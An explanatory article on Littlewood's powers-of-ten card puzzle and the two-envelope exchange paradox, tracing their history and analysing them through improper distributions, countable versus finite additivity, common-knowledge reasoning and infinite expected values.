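# Littlewood's powers-of-ten card puzzle and the exchange paradox

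## The game Littlewood printed and how it was retold

Littlewood's powers-of-ten card puzzle is a probability problem in which two players look at opposite sides of the same card. Whatever number he sees, each player can work out that the odds are strongly on his side, yet only one of them can win. The Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood published the puzzle in 1953 and credited it to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Economists later retold it with envelopes of money in place of the cards, and it is now one of a family of problems called the exchange paradox. The two versions look much alike, but the reasoning in each fails at a different point, so the exact wording of the original matters.

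### The card version

The puzzle takes up one paragraph on page 4 of Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953). It is item (4) in the chapter on mathematics with minimum "raw material", which collects results that an amateur can understand without training. For every positive integer n, the pack contains 10^n cards with n on one side and n+1 on the other, so there are ten cards with 1 and 2, a hundred with 2 and 3, and a thousand with 3 and 4. A referee draws a card at random and holds it between players A and B so that each sees only one side. The player who sees the lower number wins. A and B may each bet on themselves at even money, winning or losing the same amount, either with a bookmaker or with each other.

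Suppose A sees a 3. The card is either one of the hundred with a 2 on the back or one of the thousand with a 4 on the back. A 4 is ten times as likely as a 2, and if the back is a 4, A has the lower number and wins. So he "should" bet (the inverted commas are Littlewood's). B sees a 2 or a 4 and reasons the same way. A player who sees a 1 is certain to win, because the other side can only be a 2.

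Littlewood prints the odds in favour as "9 to 1", but in his next sentence he calls the higher number "10 times more probable" than the lower one, which makes the odds 10 to 1, or ten chances in eleven. The printed figure looks like a slip, but it doesn't affect the argument, since an even-money bet is attractive at odds of either 9 to 1 or 10 to 1. *Littlewood's Miscellany*, the enlarged edition that Béla Bollobás edited in 1986, still has 9 to 1, although it reverses Littlewood's remark, a few items later in the same chapter, on whether larger cubes can completely surround a smaller one.

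The puzzle works only if the teller first gets across to the listener what Littlewood calls the "monstrous hypothesis". He does not say what the hypothesis is, but he most likely means the idea of drawing at random from an endless pack in which each type of card outnumbers all the earlier types put together. He plainly knew it was odd, because he adds in brackets that for any number N named in advance it is "infinitely probable" that the card will carry numbers greater than N, which is impossible under any genuine probability distribution.

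Littlewood credits the game to Schrödinger in a single bracketed word. He gives no reference and does not mention whether he got the game from a letter, a lecture or a conversation, so we can safely say only that he credits Schrödinger.

### The veto game

Littlewood builds the card version from the game in item (3), directly above. That game uses the same kind of cards in indefinite supply, but without powers of ten. The player who sees the higher number wins, and either player may veto the round. Littlewood's point is that somebody vetoes every round.

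A player who sees a 1 knows that the other side is a 2, so he would lose, and he vetoes. A player who sees a 2 knows that the other side is a 1 or a 3. If it is a 1, his opponent will veto anyway, so his own veto can matter only if it is a 3, in which case he would lose. He therefore vetoes too. The same argument then applies to a player who sees a 3, whose opponent has a 2 or a 4, and it extends by induction to every number in the pack.

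Littlewood warns at the outset that this "will probably not stand up to close analysis" and asks for a little goodwill. He does not say where he expects it to fail, but one weak point is how much the players must assume about each other. To veto on a 2, a player only has to trust his opponent to veto on a 1, which is easy. To veto on a 50 by this reasoning, he has to trust an opponent who trusts an opponent, and so on through forty-nine steps down to the 1. Game theorists would require common knowledge that both players are rational. Geanakoplos's *Common Knowledge* (1992) defines common knowledge of a thing to mean that each person knows it, each knows that the others know it, each knows that the others know that, and so on, potentially without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists Littlewood's book among the early sources of such reasoning.

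*One Hundred Prisoners and a Light Bulb* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2015) analyses a riddle that is also solved by ruling out cases from the lowest number up. Someone whispers one of two consecutive numbers, counting from 0, to Anne and the other to Bill. Anne says she doesn't know Bill's number, which rules out 0 for her. Bill says he doesn't know hers, which rules out 0 and 1 for him. Anne then says she does know, which leaves only two cases: Anne has 1 and Bill has 2, or Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Either way, one of the numbers is 2. Anne and Bill speak aloud, so each can be sure that the other has ruled out the same cases, whereas Littlewood's players have only the absence of a veto to reason from.

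The card version drops the induction. The lower number wins, so a player who sees a 1 is delighted to play. Only a player who saw the highest number in the pack would be certain to lose, and the pack has no highest number, so no chain of vetoes can start. A player also learns nothing from a bookmaker's willingness to take his bet, because the bookmaker has seen neither side of the card. Littlewood replaces the induction with the relative numbers of cards, which makes the puzzle about probability.

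### Distributions, averages and swaps

A probability distribution, strictly called a *proper distribution*, assigns probabilities to all the possibilities so that they add up to 1. If Littlewood's pack contained only its first two types of card, ten with the numbers 1 and 2 and a hundred with 2 and 3, a random draw would have a proper distribution, with probability 1/11 for the first type and 10/11 for the second.

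The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives the example of an envelope that contains $50 or $100 with equal probability. Its expected value is ½ × 50 + ½ × 100 = $75. The envelope never contains $75, and Ackermans traces one naive form of the paradox to confusing the expected amount with the actual one.

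A *conditional expected value* is the same sort of average, calculated given some observation. Suppose an organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to fill two envelopes with $50 and $100 or with $100 and $200, then hands a player one at random. Before the player looks, each envelope has an expected value of $112.50. If he finds $100, the other envelope contains $50 or $200 with equal probability, so its conditional expected value is $125 and he would like to swap. If he finds $200, the other envelope contains $100 and he should keep what he has. Gill (2020) observes in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* that the player can use such figures without looking. If the other envelope had a higher conditional expected value for every amount he might find in his own, he could swap with his envelope still sealed.

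In that example the $200 breaks the pattern. An *exchange paradox* arises when nothing seems to break it, so that each of two parties seems to gain by swapping, whatever amount he finds, although their positions are symmetrical. The usual case has two envelopes, one with twice as much money as the other. In Nalebuff's *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989), Ali opens her envelope and finds $10. She assumes that Baba is equally likely to have $5 or $20, an average of $12.50, so she wants to trade. Baba reasons the same way about the amount he finds, and he wants to trade too. Norton, in *Exchange paradox*, describes the difficulty as a conflict between two claims. For each fixed amount a player may find, he can expect to gain from swapping, yet the procedure that fills the envelopes is symmetrical and can give neither player a systematic advantage.

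Littlewood's players are in the opposite position, since each prefers his own side of the card and would refuse to swap. The difference hardly matters, because it is as paradoxical for two people to each expect to win the same bet against the other as it is for them to each expect to profit from the same trade.

### Neckties, purses and envelopes

A similar puzzle appeared in print before Littlewood's. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, traces the envelope puzzle to the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik's *Les Mathématiques des Jeux* (1930). Two men argue over whose necktie is finer and ask a judge to decide, agreeing that the winner will give his tie to the loser as consolation. Each man reasons that he may lose a tie whose worth he knows but may also win a better one, so the game is to his advantage. Kraitchik restated the game with purses: whoever has more pennies gives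 them all to the other, and if the two have the same number, neither pays.

(The dates of Kraitchik's puzzle vary from writer to writer. Nalebuff quotes it from the English *Mathematical Recreations*, which he dates to 1942. Gill cites a 1953 edition and was unsure whether an earlier one already had the problem. It did, since Clark and Shackel, in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, give a page reference to the edition of 1943.)

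Kraitchik put a limit on the number of pennies and treated all cases within it as equally probable, which makes the possible gains and losses cancel. If the limit is three pennies, a man with one penny can only gain, and his average gain is 5/3 of a penny. A man with two gains 1/3 of a penny on average, and a man with three can only lose, with an average loss of 2 pennies. These averages add up to zero. Martin Gardner, who turned the purses into wallets, complained that this answer does not explain what is wrong with the two men's reasoning. Nalebuff, who quotes the complaint, also found the answer less than satisfactory. With a limit, the fault is at least visible, because a man whose purse is at the limit is wrong to think that the game favours him. The case without a limit is harder to answer.

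Gill also points to a 1951 paper by the statistician David Blackwell as a "highly disguised" appearance of the paradox, two years before Littlewood's book. The modern two-envelope problem came later, by word of mouth. The statistician Sandy Zabell heard it from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation, wrote about it in 1988, and named the whole class of problems the "exchange paradox". The economist Hal Varian got it from Zabell, and Nalebuff got it from Varian. Nalebuff posed it in his puzzle column in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the spring of 1988 and printed readers' solutions in 1989.

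Littlewood is not part of that chain. Gill calls Schrödinger's problem only a "possible ancestry", which seems right on the evidence. Even so, Littlewood's book is now listed first in the further reading on the two-envelope paradox in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*.

### How the powers of ten moved

The card game joined the envelopes in Nalebuff's 1989 column, already changed from Littlewood's version. Nalebuff got it from a reader, Ian Jewitt of Bristol, who wrote in about Littlewood's book. In the column, the pack starts one step lower, with a single card marked 0 and 1, then ten marked 1 and 2, and so on. The higher number wins, as in the veto game. Each player therefore believes he has only one chance in eleven of winning (a figure that agrees with odds of 10 to 1, not Littlewood's 9 to 1) and would rather have the other's side of the card. There is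 no longer a bookmaker, and instead of being eager to bet on what they see, both players are eager to swap it. This change suits a column about envelopes and leaves the arithmetic intact.

The phrase "monstrous hypothesis" has been used in three different senses. Nalebuff first applies it to the distribution of the cards, as Littlewood probably meant it. Jewitt, whom he quotes, takes it to mean that all positive whole numbers are equally likely, but Littlewood's pack favours each number over the one before by ten to one. A few pages later, Nalebuff uses the phrase for an infinite expected value in a game with money, which is a separate problem.

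Another of Nalebuff's readers, Andrew Postlewaite, sent in a hybrid in which consecutive numbers become prizes. Two people wear consecutive whole numbers on their foreheads, and the one with the higher number collects that many dollars from the other. Someone who sees a 43 has either a 42, and will lose $43, or a 44, and will win $44. If the two are equally likely, he expects to gain 50 cents, and by the same reasoning so does his opponent. Unlike in Littlewood's game, the numbers set the amount paid.

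Three years later, Geanakoplos credited Littlewood with a version in which two brothers have envelopes containing 10^n and 10^(n+1) dollars, and each may ask to swap. The envelopes appear in neither the 1953 edition of *A Mathematician's Miscellany* nor the enlarged one. Geanakoplos already knew about the envelopes, since Nalebuff's column cites him for an explanation of why the two parties cannot both gain. The column also describes Littlewood's cards within a few pages of the envelopes. That may be where the two puzzles were mixed up, though this is a guess.

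The money version changes the powers of ten from numbers of cards to sums of money. Littlewood's players stake equal amounts, so the bet is attractive only because a player believes he is ten times likelier to win than to lose. In the money version the chances can be even, and the bet is attractive because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. A brother who finds $1,000 stands to gain $9,000 or lose $900, so at even chances the other envelope is worth $5,050 to him on average.

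The change from cards to money also changes where an error could lie. In the money version, an organiser can choose n by rolling a die and fill two envelopes accordingly, so the distribution can be proper, but the expected value may be infinite if the prizes have no upper limit. That problem cannot arise in the card version, because nobody wins or loses more than his stake, however large the number on the card, so any fault must lie in the pack.

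## Why every number favours the bet in the card version

The count that favours a player who sees a 3 works for any number n greater than 1. The pack has 10^(n−1) cards with n−1 on the back and 10^n with n+1. If every card is equally likely to come up, and each side is equally likely to face A, he has the lower number with probability

10^n / (10^n + 10^(n−1)) = 10/11.

At even money he wins his stake with probability 10/11 and loses it with probability 1/11, so his conditional expected gain is 9/11 of the stake, or about $82 on a bet of $100. A player who sees a 1 can't lose.

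The n cancels, so A can do this sum before the referee holds up the card. He knows that whatever number he sees, he will want to bet, so it seems he should want to bet already. B can reason the same way. But before either of them looks, their positions are symmetrical and each has an even chance.

A bookmaker could exploit such players by taking a $100 bet from each. He pays one and collects from the other, so the bets themselves break even every round. But each player values his own bet at about $82 and should be willing to pay, say, $80 to make it, so the bookmaker clears $160 a round without risk. Pruss (2019), in *Suppose I have an infinitely deep deck of cards*, describes a very similar game. Alice and Bob each get a card from a shuffled deck numbered with all the positive integers, and the higher card wins. Whatever Alice sees, she knows that only finitely many cards are lower than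 hers, so she is nearly sure that she has lost and will pay a broker $80 to swap. Bob does the same, so the broker profits every round.

### A pack of 1,110 cards

If the pack is finite and has only the first three types of card, we can count every case. There are ten cards with 1 and 2, a hundred with 2 and 3, and a thousand with 3 and 4. Each of the 1,110 cards can face A either way round, which makes 2,220 equally likely cases.

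| Number A sees | Cases | Wins | Losses | Net gain, in stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 | +900 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Total | 2,220 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 0 |

The odds of 10 to 1 are correct for a player who sees a 2 or a 3. He still wins only half the time overall, because he sees a 4 in 45% of cases and then always loses. If he bets with a bookmaker and sits out whenever he sees a 4, he wins 1,110 of his 1,220 bets.

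In this pack, both players want to bet on only 110 of the 1,110 cards. That isn't paradoxical, since two people with different information can each have good reason to expect to win. On the other thousand cards, one of them is looking at a 4 and knows better. (If they can bet only with each other, even those 110 bets disappear. A player with a 4 refuses, so a player with a 3 can find a taker only if the other side is a 2, in which case he loses. He refuses too, and the veto game runs again from the top down.)

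A bigger pack doesn't help. Adding 10,000 cards with 4 and 5 makes a 4 a good number to see, but now a 5 always loses, and a player sees it in 10,000 of 22,220 cases, which is again 45%. However many types one adds, a player sees the top number in just over 45% of cases, the number below it in about 49.5%, and all the others in the remaining 5% or so. Any particular number becomes rarer as the pack grows. A player sees a 3 in half the cases with three types of card, in 5% with four types and in 0.5% with five.

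The endless pack has no top number, so no player ever sees a number that is certain to lose. The players' reasoning leaves out the 45% of cases that belonged to the top number, but those cases haven't turned into wins for anybody.

### No proper distribution fits

No method of choosing the card can give the players these odds. For a player who sees n to win with probability 10/11, the card type (n, n+1) must be ten times as likely as the type before it. If the first type had a probability of one in a million, the seventh would have a probability of 1 and the eighth a probability of 10, which is impossible. Any other positive starting probability also eventually leads to a probability above 1, and if the first type has probability zero, so do all the rest. The weights 10, 100, 1,000 and so on form an *improper distribution*. They give a definite ratio between any two types of card, but their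 total is infinite, so no scaling can make them add up to 1.

A more general argument doesn't depend on powers of ten. It uses *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an endless list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. A must see 1 or 2 or 3 or some later number, so his overall chance of winning is

P(A wins) = P(A sees 1) × P(A wins given 1) + P(A sees 2) × P(A wins given 2) + …

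If every conditional probability on the right is at least 10/11, and the probabilities of seeing the various numbers add up to 1, then A wins with probability at least 10/11, and so does B. Their chances then add up to at least 20/11. But exactly one of them wins, so their chances must add up to 1. The same contradiction follows if each player's chance of winning is 51% whatever number they see.

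This argument also explains the 45% figure. Suppose the players' odds hold except for a set of numbers that a player sees with probability q. He then wins with probability at least (1 − q) × 10/11. When the game treats the players alike, his chance of winning can't exceed ½, so q is at least 9/20, or 45%, however the cards are chosen.

Gill calls the lack of a proper distribution a "cheap way out" of the envelope puzzle, and he has a point. If the smaller amount is equally likely to be any of a hundred successive powers of two, the player sees the lowest or highest possible amount only once in a hundred games. In every other game, the other envelope is exactly as likely to hold twice the amount seen as half of it, and a longer list of amounts makes the exceptions as rare as one likes. No proper distribution comes this close in the card version, so there the lack of one is a full answer for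 anyone who accepts countable additivity.

### What a number must give away

The 20/11 argument does not cover games in which each player has exactly an even chance whatever he sees, such as Postlewaite's game with numbers on foreheads, because the two chances then add up to exactly 1. A theorem of Gill's excludes these games. If two random numbers A and B are never equal, and exchanging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, then the chance that A is the lower number, given its value, cannot be 1/2 for every value A might take.

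When A is the higher number, it exceeds B every time, so its average in those cases is greater than B's. By symmetry, B's average in those cases equals A's average when A is the lower number. A is therefore larger on average when it is the higher of the two, so its value must give some information about which it is. In the pack of 1,110 cards, the average number a player sees is about 2.9 when he wins and 3.9 when he loses.

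The expected values might be infinite, so Gill first applies a strictly increasing, bounded function, such as the arctangent, to both numbers. This keeps their order and makes the expected values finite, so the theorem holds even if the original expected values are infinite.

Gill also shows that, for any cut-off, the player's chance of having the lower number is at most ½ when averaged over all the numbers at or above it, weighted by how often they occur. In the finite pack, a player who sees a 3 or a 4 wins 1,000 times in 2,100. Littlewood's players would need to win ten times in eleven at or above this cut-off and every other.

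Samet, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) had already proved a related theorem, without assuming symmetry, in *One Observation behind Two-Envelope Puzzles*. They showed that unless the order of several random numbers is fixed from the start, at least one of the numbers carries information about the order. If two numbers are symmetrical and one carries this information, so does the other. Gill's basic theorem therefore follows from theirs, as he acknowledges, though his version also gives the direction of the effect.

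Their proof uses thresholds, and for Littlewood's cards 1½, 2½, 3½ and so on are enough. If neither number carried any information about the order, then for each threshold the probability that it falls between the two numbers would be zero. But every card has a threshold between its two numbers. By countable additivity, these zero probabilities add up to zero, so the referee would have no chance of drawing any card. Samet and colleagues note that only this last step needs countable additivity.

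### De Finetti's way out

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti would have rejected that step. He required only *finite additivity*, which says that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up when there are finitely many of them. His standard example was a fair lottery with infinitely many numbered tickets, in which each ticket has probability zero but one is certain to win. Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity* that de Finetti objected to countable additivity because it rules out this lottery and forces people to put nearly all the probability on some finite set of tickets. He found it strange that a purely formal axiom should require such an uneven judgement.

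Drawing a card from Littlewood's pack is equivalent to the same lottery. If the ten cards of the first type are numbered 1 to 10, the next hundred 11 to 110, and so on, then drawing a card at random means drawing a number at random from all the positive integers.

The finite packs suggest which probabilities to use for the endless pack. As the pack grows, the probability of seeing any particular number tends to zero. A's chance of winning stays at ½, and his chance given any number above 1 is 10/11 once the pack extends past that number. A finitely additive probability can keep all these values in the endless pack. The 10/11 can't be calculated there by ordinary division, which would mean dividing zero by zero, so the conditional probabilities have to come from the finite packs as well.

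Some probabilities do not approach a limit as the pack grows. The lower number on the card is odd with probability close to 10/11 if the last type added has an odd lower number, and close to 1/11 if it has an even one. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (Kerkvliet, 2015) handles a similar difficulty with a generalised limit that assigns a value to every bounded sequence. Such limits exist only if one assumes a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without showing how to construct them. In Kerkvliet's lottery, the chance of an even number can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the limit chosen, but every such limit gives Littlewood's players the same odds.

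So A's chance of winning is ½ before he looks and at least 10/11 given any number he might see. His probabilities therefore lack *conglomerability*, the property that if a probability is at least p given every possible observation, it is also at least p before any observation. Countably additive probabilities always have this property when the possible observations form an endless list, as they do here.

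The corresponding rule for choices is the *countable sure-thing principle*, which states that if one option is better given each of an endless list of possible observations, it is better before observing. A follower of de Finetti has to reject that principle too. On this view, A is right to be indifferent to the bet beforehand and to want it afterwards. De Finetti accepted that passing from the finite to the infinite brings such surprises, which he called "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them".

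### Is countable additivity compulsory?

Howson calls that reply "disingenuous" and argues against it with an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins, restated here with cards. The referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads he draws from Littlewood's endless pack. On tails he uses a proper distribution in which each type of card is half as likely as the one before. If A sees a 5, he becomes certain that the coin fell tails, because a 5 had probability zero on heads and a positive probability on tails. Any other number would have made him equally certain. So before he looks, he gives heads an even chance even though he knows he will give it no chance once he sees the card. Every number has a positive probability beforehand, so this result does not come from dividing zero by zero.

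A bookmaker can also exploit a single player. Before the draw, A thinks it fair to bet $100 at even money that B will win. After seeing his number, he will pay $80 for an even-money bet of $100 on himself. The two bets cancel, so A loses $80 whoever wins. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states a general theorem of this kind by Heath and Sudderth. If conglomerability fails, some countable collection of bets guarantees a loss, even though each bet is favourable by the relevant conditional probabilities.

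De Finetti's answer to such traps was to require only that no finite set of bets guarantee a loss. He thought it begged the question to assume that an infinite collection of fair bets is fair as a whole. A makes only two bets in any one round, but the bookmaker can be sure of his $80 only if A is willing to bet whichever of the infinitely many possible numbers he sees. De Finetti's answer is consistent, but it looks weak in this game, where the sums are small and A can see the whole trap in advance.

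How much the betting argument proves depends on which infinite collections of bets one allows. In *Coherence of Countably Many Bets*, Stern and Kadane (2013) first allow collections whose prices have a finite total in any order and whose payoffs always converge. A person can then avoid a guaranteed loss exactly when his probabilities are countably additive. If the prices need only converge in some particular order, the test is much stricter and rules out even picking a random point on a line segment, which nobody wants to give up. So a defender of countable additivity has to explain why the first rule is the right one.

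Howson himself relies on a weaker principle. He argues that if each statement in an endless list has probability 1, the statement that all of them are true should also have probability 1, because certainty should carry over from premises to conclusions. In Littlewood's endless pack, "A doesn't see a 1", "A doesn't see a 2" and so on each have probability 1, but together they imply that A sees no number. Howson's rule therefore excludes the pack without requiring full countable additivity, which he leaves open. This seems the better objection, since it doesn't depend on bookmakers or infinite sums of money.

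Some eminent figures have had reservations about the rule. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the statistician Leonard Savage knew "of no argument leading to the requirement of countable additivity" and thought it natural to want uniform probabilities over the integers. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms made the rule standard, thought its empirical meaning "almost impossible to elucidate", according to *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026). He adopted it because it was useful. Many central theorems depend on it, including the strong law of large numbers in its usual form, but it is less necessary for learning from evidence than one might expect. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) constructs probabilities that violate the rule and still converge to the truth as the evidence comes in.

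Howson points out that conglomerability can fail even with countable additivity when the possible observations are too numerous to list, like the points on a line. A defender of finite additivity can fairly ask why failure is tolerable there but not for a list of whole numbers. This shows that conglomerability is a poor foundation for countable additivity, but it doesn't make the endless pack more believable.

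### Small stakes, same trouble

Whichever side is right, the stakes are fixed, so infinite expected value is not involved. Rawling distinguishes two cases in *Perspectives on a Pair of Envelopes* (1997). If probabilities are countably additive, expected utility must be infinite for an option to be better given every item on an endless list yet no better overall. This happens in some envelope games with proper distributions. If probabilities are only finitely additive, it can also happen with *bounded utility*, a measure of how good outcomes are that never exceeds a fixed limit, and with only finitely many possible outcomes.

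Crooked Timber's *The point of paradox* (2004) classes the whole two-envelope problem as a paradox of finitely additive probability. That description fits Littlewood's cards better than it fits envelopes filled from a proper distribution. In the card version, both players want to bet even though the payoffs are already capped. Economists often cap utility to remove an infinite expected value, but doing so would not remove the paradox here.

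## When the powers of ten are the prizes

The money version in Geanakoplos's 1992 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* limits the prizes. A father picks a whole number n from 1 to 6 with equal probability, puts 10^n dollars in one envelope and 10^(n+1) dollars in another, and gives them at random to his two sons. One son finds $10,000. His brother is equally likely to have $1,000 or $100,000, so the other envelope is worth $50,500 on average. The brother has in fact found $1,000 and, by the same reasoning, values the other envelope at $5,050 on average, so both sons want to swap.

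Neither has made a mistake. The largest possible prize is $10 million, and a son who found that much would lose $9 million by swapping. A son finds $10 million one time in twelve, just often enough for the loss to cancel the average gains from all the smaller amounts, so a son who always swapped would gain nothing on average.

### What the brothers learn from each other

The father asks each son in private whether he would like the other envelope, as though his answer alone would settle the matter. Both say yes. The father then tells each son what his brother said and asks again.

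A son with $10 million would have said no in the first round, so two yeses rule that amount out. In the second round, a son with $1 million would therefore know that his brother had only $100,000, and he would refuse. Both sons say yes again, which rules out $1 million, and two more yeses in the third round rule out $100,000 in the same way. In the fourth round, the son with $10,000 knows that his brother must have $1,000, and he refuses. The son with $1,000 still says yes, because his brother may have $10,000.

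The sons learn nothing new about the money from the first two rounds. The son with $10,000 knew from the start that his brother had at most $100,000, and the son with $1,000 knew that his brother had at most $10,000. The sons do learn more about each other's knowledge, but the son with $10,000 can use this to infer something new about his brother's envelope only after the third round.

If the swap needs both sons to agree, they don't have to go through the rounds. A son with $10 million would refuse. A son with $1 million could then swap only with a brother who had $100,000, so he would refuse too, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller amount down to $100. A son with $10 can safely agree, but his brother has $100 and will refuse. The sons with $10,000 and $1,000 both refuse at once, provided each trusts the other to reason this way.

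Geanakoplos and Sebenius gave the general result behind this in *Don't Bet on It*, a 1982 working paper that became a journal article the next year. Suppose two people start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge what each could observe in every possible case. Simply discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable then reveals enough of their private information to make it unacceptable. People who start from different probabilities can still find bets they both like.

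The double-or-half envelopes behave the same way when there is a limit on the amounts. Nalebuff credits this solution to Varian, and adds that it is not enough to point out that someone with a very large amount would refuse to swap. The solver has to carry the induction all the way down, so that "hardly ever" becomes "never". The two players need not agree on the limit, as long as both accept that there is one.

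Without a limit, the induction has no base case. If swapping looks good at every amount, a player agrees to swap whatever he has found, so the other player learns nothing from his agreement.

### Removing the limit

Geanakoplos's equal probabilities would form an improper distribution on an endless list of prizes, so the probabilities have to fall as the prizes rise. Let the smaller prize be 10^n dollars with probability (1 − r)r^n, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where r is between 0 and 1. Each pair of prizes is r times as probable as the pair before it, and the probabilities add up to 1. A fair coin toss determines who gets which envelope.

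A player who finds $1 knows that the other envelope contains $10. A player who finds a larger amount x has either the larger prize of one pair or the smaller prize of the next. The second case is r times as probable as the first, so the other envelope contains x/10 with probability 1/(1 + r) and 10x with probability r/(1 + r). Its conditional expected value is

x(10r + 1/10) / (1 + r).

This is greater than x when 10r + 1/10 is greater than 1 + r, which simplifies to r > 1/10. The condition does not depend on x, so swapping raises the expected prize at every amount if r exceeds 1/10, and only at $1 if r is below 1/10.

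The same threshold decides whether the expected prize is finite. The smaller prize has an expected value of

(1 − r) × (1 + 10r + (10r)² + …),

because each prize is ten times the one before and r times as probable. If r is below 1/10, the terms shrink and the total is (1 − r)/(1 − 10r). If r is 1/10 or more, they don't shrink and the total is infinite. At exactly 1/10 the expected prize is already infinite, but a player with more than $1 is indifferent between the two envelopes.

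For r = 1/2, the organiser can toss a coin until it lands tails and let n be the number of heads. Zvi Mendlowitz posed this case in a forum discussion that forms the basis of Cut the Knot's *Two Envelopes Paradox*. A player who finds an amount x greater than $1 has one chance in three of gaining 9x by switching and two in three of losing 0.9x, so he expects to gain 2.4x. If he finds $100, he expects $340 from the other envelope.

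Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, explains how both players can be right about such figures. Suppose A has $100 and B has $1,000. A averages over all the games in which he finds $100, and in two-thirds of them B has $10. B averages over the games in which he finds $1,000. These are different sets of games, and each player would gain on average by swapping throughout his own set. But if A announces that he has $100 while B's envelope is still sealed, B has to average over A's set. B's envelope is then worth $340 on average, so he would lose $240 on average by swapping.

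For r = 1/20, if a player finds more than $1, the other envelope is worth on average only 4/7 of that amount. A player with $10 can expect about $5.71 from the other envelope, so he should keep what he has. A player with $1 should swap, for a certain gain of $9. There is still no largest prize, but the expected value of an envelope is $10.45, and a player who always swaps gains nothing on average. He finds $1 in 47.5% of games, which adds $4.275 to his average gain, and his expected losses at $10, $100, $1,000 and so on total the same amount. The paradox therefore requires both prizes without a limit and probabilities that fall slowly enough to make the expected value infinite.

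### The same game in powers of two

The same reasoning works for factors other than ten. If the larger prize is c times the smaller, the threshold for r is 1/c, both for swapping to be favorable at every amount and for the expected value to become infinite. Most of the literature uses powers of two, which is why Norton requires a ratio between 1/2 and 1.

Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, used such distributions to argue against the suggestion that the paradox disappears once a player assigns proper probabilities to the amounts in advance. In his example, as Clark and Shackel report it, the smaller amount is 2^n with probability 1/3 × (2/3)^n, so the ratio of successive probabilities is 2/3. A player who finds 1 is sure to double it by switching. For any other amount, the expected value of the other envelope is 11/10 of the amount found. Gill uses the same distribution and also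 gets 11/10, but he prints the chance that the other envelope has more as 3/5 when it should be 2/5.

Nalebuff's earlier example has a more serious slip. He makes the probability that the smaller amount is 2^n proportional to (1/√2)^n, and concludes that the odds are always two to one that a player has the larger amount. The player would then be indifferent to swapping, and would want to swap if the probabilities fell any more slowly. But Nalebuff's constant of proportionality is about 2.41 when it should be about 0.29, which would give the first pair a probability above 1. Norton could not recover the constant or some of the calculations that follow it.

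The two-to-one odds are right for the Ali and Baba game, in which the organiser fills Ali's envelope first and then tosses a coin to decide whether Baba gets double or half. Nalebuff seems to have applied them to the game in which the organiser shuffles the envelopes. In that game, his distribution makes the other envelope worth about 12% more on average than the amount found, so his conclusion still holds. Both players want to swap at every amount, and the expected value is infinite.

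### Why the expected value must be infinite

These examples all come from one family of distributions, but a short argument covers every case. Nathan Bowler gives it in the discussion on Cut the Knot, and Gill gives much the same one. Call the amounts in the two envelopes A and B, and suppose that for every value A might take, the conditional expected value of B is greater than that value. If the expected values are finite, averaging over all the values of A gives

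E(B) > E(A),

where E stands for the expected value. But the organiser assigned the envelopes at random, so A and B have the same distribution and E(B) = E(A). Both statements can't be true, so the expected values must be infinite. An infinite E(B) is not greater than an infinite E(A), and the contradiction disappears.

The same kind of averaging gave the players in the card version a combined chance of 20/11. A chance of winning can't be infinite, so the contradiction rules out the distribution in that game. In the money version, the distribution is possible as long as the average prize isn't finite.

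The argument also explains why the no-bet theorem doesn't settle the endless game. Geanakoplos, as Nalebuff reports, reasons that two people who would trade whatever they found should be willing to trade before they look. At that point they have the same beliefs about both envelopes and must value them equally, so they can't both expect a gain. The reasoning works only if the envelopes have well-defined expected values.

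Nalebuff extends the result to players who don't value every dollar equally. If each player decides by expected utility and wants to swap whatever amount they find, the expected utility of an envelope must be infinite. The weights in his printed proof seem to repeat the slip about shuffled envelopes, but Bowler's argument gives the result directly, with the utilities of A and B in place of the amounts.

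Suppose, for example, that a player values each extra zero equally, so that going from $100 to $1,000 is as good as going from $10 to $100. A swap then gains or loses one zero. Since r is less than 1, the loss is always more probable, and the player should swap only if he has $1. This removes the paradox from the r = 1/2 game, but an organiser can restore it with larger prizes. If the envelopes contain 10^(10^n) and 10^(10^(n+1)) dollars, the numbers of zeros are successive powers of ten, and the player should again swap at every amount. If utility is bounded, no choice of prizes can restore the paradox, because a quantity that never exceeds a fixed limit can't have an infinite average.

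### Where the gain goes

The r = 1/2 game is easier to follow if the organiser stops after three pairs: $1 and $10, $10 and $100, and $100 and $1,000. Rescaled to add up to 1, their probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A player who always swaps gets the following results.

| Amount found | Probability | Average gain from swapping | Contribution to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4/14 | +$9 | +18/7 |
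| $10 | 6/14 | +$24 | +72/7 |
| $100 | 3/14 | +$240 | +360/7 |
| $1,000 | 1/14 | −$900 | −450/7 |
| Total | 1 | | 0 |

The gains at $10 and $100 are 2.4 times the amount found, as in the endless game. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains and the gain at $1 add up to $450/7, or about $64, and the loss at $1,000, weighted the same way, cancels them.

In the finite card packs, a player sees the top number, and loses, in at least 45% of cases. Here he sees the top prize only once in fourteen games, and less often as the organiser adds pairs. With ten pairs, he sees it once in 2,046 games. But the top prize is then $10 billion, and swapping it loses $9 billion, which lowers his average by about $4.4 million per game. A player could be ahead from swapping for hundreds of games before he met the loss that offsets all his gains.

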